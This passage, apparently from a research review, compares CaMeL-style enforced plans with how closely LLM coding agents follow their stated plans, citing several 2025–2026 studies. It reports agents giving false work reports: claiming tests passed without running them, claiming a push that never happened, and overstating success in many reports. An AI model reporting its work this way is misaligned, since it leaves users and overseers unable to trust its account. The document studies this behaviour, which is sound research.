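CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a design of this kind. It turns the user's request into a small program, and ordinary software, rather than a language model, runs it. If the request is to send Priya the minutes of the last meeting, the program might find the latest minutes, look up Priya's address and send the file there. The text of the minutes can fill in a value in the program, but it cannot add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the programs are written in a restricted version of Python, and that the system checks each tool call against rules about where the data came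 from and the context in which the agent wants to use it.

The guarantee therefore covers which steps the agent may take and which data may go into them. Someone who has read the program can rule out that the agent will delete the minutes, even if they can't predict what is in them. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that even restricted Python has features that make programs difficult to analyze in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. A fixed program also cannot ensure that the minutes are correct or that Priya should have them.

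This design is very close to the plan-as-program view. The software that runs the program has no judgment, as in the systems Agre and Chapman criticized, and their objections explain its drawbacks. If the user asks the system to do whatever is on a list that Priya has sent, nobody can write all the steps into a program before reading the list. The system must then ask the user, leave the task undone or relax its rules. An agent free to improvise could complete some tasks that this one cannot. This limitation matters little for sending minutes, but it could prevent the system from doing most of an open-ended job.

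The predictability comes from enforcing the plan. If an ordinary language agent received the same program as advice, an observer could read the same plan but could no longer rule out a further step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found a similar difference in practice. Agents kept to the structure of their plans much better when the software that carried out the plans was built for that type of plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a weaker safeguard, in which a second model grades each plan for danger and the program stops the agent if the plan fails. This would catch a dangerous plan, but not a dangerous action that the agent takes outside a harmless plan.

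Enforcement can also work where there is no plan. If the server room is locked and the delivery robot has no key, the observer can be sure that the robot will not go in, whatever it has planned.

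## How closely language-model agents follow the plans they state

Most coding agents have no enforcement like CaMeL's, so they can write a plan and then do something else. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used such agents to test Suchman's view that plans are resources for action, and that much of the order in what people do comes from how they describe it afterwards. This view was hard to test quantitatively with earlier planning systems because they wrote no accounts of their own work. A coding agent writes one account before it acts and another when it finishes, and other software logs what it does in between.

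### Three records of a session

The data came from a collection of real coding sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions, and looked for three records in each session:

- The stated plan may be in prose or in a task list that some agents keep.
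- The log lists every action the agent took, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent does not write it.
- The report is the agent's final message to the user.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. Scripts then sorted the steps, actions and claims into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else. This turned each record into a sequence of types that could be compared with the others.

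The comparison relies on the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, even with other items in between. If *P* is the plan, *L* the log and |*P*| the number of steps in the plan, divergence is

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

It is 0 if every planned type of action occurs in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

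Om = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim refers to) / |L|.

The repair index measures whether the report, *R*, resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

An invented session shows how the scoring works.

| Record | Content | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings file, edit the login code, run the tests, update the changelog | read, write, execute, write |
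| Log | Opens the settings file, opens the login code, edits it, opens a test file, edits the login code again | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | "I edited the login code, ran the tests and updated the changelog." | write, execute, write |

The plan and the log share the sequence read, write, write, which covers three of the four planned steps, so divergence is 0.25. Only the claim about the login code matches any of the five actions, and it matches one, so omission is 0.8. The plan contains all three of the report's types in order, while the log contains only two, so the repair index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

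The example also shows how coarse the types are. The agent never touched the changelog, but its second edit to the login code counts as the changelog step. Anyone reading the log would conclude that the agent had dropped half of its plan, rather than a quarter.

### How often the agents departed from their plans

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their stated steps. Mean divergence was 0.357, presumably higher than the abandonment rate because it also counts steps done out of order. Divergence in individual sessions covered the full range from 0 to 1.

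Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between an agent's divergence from its plan and whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). They conclude that "divergence was not deviance", meaning that departing from a plan was an ordinary part of the work rather than a fault.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a dissatisfied developer can tell the agent to redo the work instead of editing it. In a later release of the same collection, Baumann and colleagues found that in half of all turns, users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it. Agents may also have abandoned some steps because the user asked for something else.

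On average, 87 percent of executed action types appeared in no stated plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat this figure as a measure of improvisation, because plans are much shorter than sessions. The median plan had six steps, and the median session had 59 actions. If each step accounts for one action, an agent that carried out all six steps and did nothing unnecessary would still leave 53 of its 59 actions, or 90 percent, outside the plan. A single planned step, such as fixing a login bug, might take ten reads and three edits.

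### How many plans survive whole

The abandonment rate is an average over steps, so it does not determine how often agents complete whole plans. If an agent drops each step independently with probability 0.277, it completes a five-step plan with probability 0.723⁵, or about 20 percent. If agents instead either completed a plan or dropped it entirely, the same abandonment rate would mean that they completed about 72 percent of plans.

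The steps are probably not independent. If the user changes the goal, all the remaining steps may become pointless at once, and a failed step can block the ones that depend on it. Agents may also be less likely to follow later steps than earlier ones. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared a model's internal activity with and without its written plan in the conversation. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference at the second action after the plan was about a quarter of the difference at the first. However, the two conversations also differed in length, and in Qwen3 the difference in activity grew over time.

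*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* directly measures whether agents follow whole plans. Three models each wrote a plan and then received it as advice. A run counted as following the plan only if the agent carried out every step the checking program could score, in the stated order. The agent could take other actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models, in percent of runs.

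| Tasks | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| Fixing bugs in software (SWE-bench) | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |

The coding figures for the shortest plans here are close to the 20 percent in the illustration, but the two are not comparable because this checker matched specific steps rather than six broad types. The household figures are also evidence against every step having the same independent chance of surviving. For one model, Gemma-4-26B, the share fell from 50 percent for plans of four or five steps to 5 percent for plans of six or seven, when equal, independent chances would have produced a fall to about a third. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and each run had a limited number of actions, either of which could explain the steeper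 drop.

The checker is also fairly unreliable. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker agreed with each of them about equally well. Agre and Chapman had expected viewers of their arcade tapes to agree on whether a player had followed an instruction. Such agreement may be harder to reach than they thought, at least for plans with several steps.

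### Reports that lean toward the plan

The agents' final reports mentioned 9.4 percent of their actions. Some omission was inevitable, since the reports made a median of four claims and could hardly cover 59 actions. But the reports also gave little idea of the overall course of the work. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

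Most reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair index was exactly 0, and the index was positive in 38.7 percent of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. However, the index rose with divergence, by 0.77 as divergence went from 0 to 1, or by 0.73 after controlling for the lengths of the three records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent departs from its plan, its report tends to drift back toward the plan.

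Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The repair index then cannot be positive, whatever the agent writes. More generally,

Rep ≤ Div × |P| / |R|,

so there is more room for a positive index as divergence rises. The invented session is exactly at this limit, since 0.25 × 4/3 is 0.33. The limit does not force the index to rise, and the controls for length do not remove it. A useful check would be to replace each report with one from another session and see how much of the slope remains. Until then, the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

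Some agents reported work that does not appear in their logs. One wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through test files but never run a test. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contains no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to try to measure how common unsupported claims were. Its judgments matched a human coder's on only 56 percent of a sample and were too lenient toward the agents, so the researchers draw no conclusion from them.

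Two other studies give better evidence on this point. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69 percent overstated the agent's success. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. Of these episodes, 23 percent involved inaccurate reporting, and that share grew over time while the episodes became less frequent.

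Neither study checks whether false reports resemble the plan. If an agent planned to run the tests and wrongly reports that they passed, the report would be consistent with drift, but the agent might equally be imitating how reports of finished work usually end.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding sessions, and 83 percent of these used one tool, Claude Code. When measuring divergence, they left out more than half of the sessions, mostly because they could not recover a plan. Agents may be more likely to write plans for long or complicated tasks, so the results may not hold for sessions without a plan.

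The agents' plans are hard to identify. In 535 sessions, the agent left both a task list and a prose plan, and the two matched poorly, with an average agreement score of 0.275 out of 1. Agents usually wrote the task list early, in terms of what the user had asked for. They tended to write the prose plan later, after reading some code, and it covered the next few steps. The study pools the two, so if an agent replaced its old plan with a new one and followed the new one exactly, the old steps could still count as abandoned.

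Measurement errors can make agents seem to follow their plans either less or more closely than they do. A hand check of 171 steps that the language model had extracted from prose found that 33 were not in the text, so some steps counted as abandoned may never have been planned. A short plan can also match a long log by accident, because almost any long coding session includes reading, writing and running commands. The study therefore does not measure the plans' predictive value, since someone who knew only that the agent was writing software might have guessed many of the same steps.

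A poker study shows how much the method of extracting a decision can affect the results. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models state a decision and then act. When the models marked their decision with an explicit label, the action contradicted it in only 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases. When a simple program looked for the decision in their prose, the apparent rate was 22 to 26 percent, because the program often picked up options that the model had mentioned and rejected. Agents therefore seem to do what they say they will do next, at least when choosing between a few clear moves, and the failures occur in long plans.

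### Whether departures do any harm

Most of these measurements show that agents often depart from plans of several steps when nothing enforces them. There is less agreement on whether this matters. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, treat following a plan, having a good plan and reaching the goal separately, since an agent can faithfully follow a bad plan. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that changing course helps coding agents when it gets them out of an unproductive loop, but can also lead them away from a promising approach.

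*From Plan to Action* provides the best evidence because it changes the plan and observes the effect. It covers 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. Because these plans came from the instructions, the results may not fully apply to plans that agents make themselves.

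All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, even those that had followed it poorly. Repeating the plan every five steps improved their results. But GPT-5 mini often skipped the plan's reproduction test on easier problems, and Devstral-small kept writing that test before the fix after its instructions had reversed the order. Devstral-small also followed much of the standard workflow when it had no plan, so a close match between plan and action does not prove that the plan was responsible. The paper concludes that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

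Enforcing a plan can help or hurt, depending on the task and the model. In the household tasks of *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, all three models did better when a program made them revise the remaining plan after every step than when it held them to the original plan. In the bug-fixing tasks, two of the three did better when held to the original plan.

### What the results mean for Suchman's argument

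The data fit Suchman's claim that a plan cannot specify everything needed to carry it out. With six-step plans, the agents had to work out most of their 59 actions themselves. But defenders of partial plans would also expect this.

The evidence also gives fair support to the view that departing from a plan is a normal part of acting. Agents departed from their plans in sessions of every kind, and *From Plan to Action* shows that some departures were sensible. But Vera and Simon could accept this view too, since an agent following the kind of strategy they had in mind would often depart from a written list.

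The results on final reports offer some support for Suchman's idea that people use plans afterwards to make what they did look orderly, as the accounting clerks did with their files. The built-in link between divergence and repair limits this evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also acknowledge that they cannot tell why the drift occurs. The plan is often still in the text the model receives when it writes the report, so the model may be reusing the plan's wording.

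The 5,851 sessions do not test Suchman's strongest claim, that plans do not generate action, because nobody reran a session with a different plan. The agents carried out most of their stated steps, but they might have done so without stating them. Experiments that changed a model's plan or reasoning count against Suchman's claim, at least for language models. Changing the instructed plan changed what the coding agents did. On a smaller scale, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that giving a model the reasoning from a different decision strongly shifted its next move in a simple grid world.

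None of this shows how people use plans. Language models learn from text in which people announce what they will do and report what they have done, so they may describe their plans and actions the way people do but act differently. Testing Suchman's claim about people would require a similar comparison of human plans, actions and reports, preferably with some of the plans changed at random.
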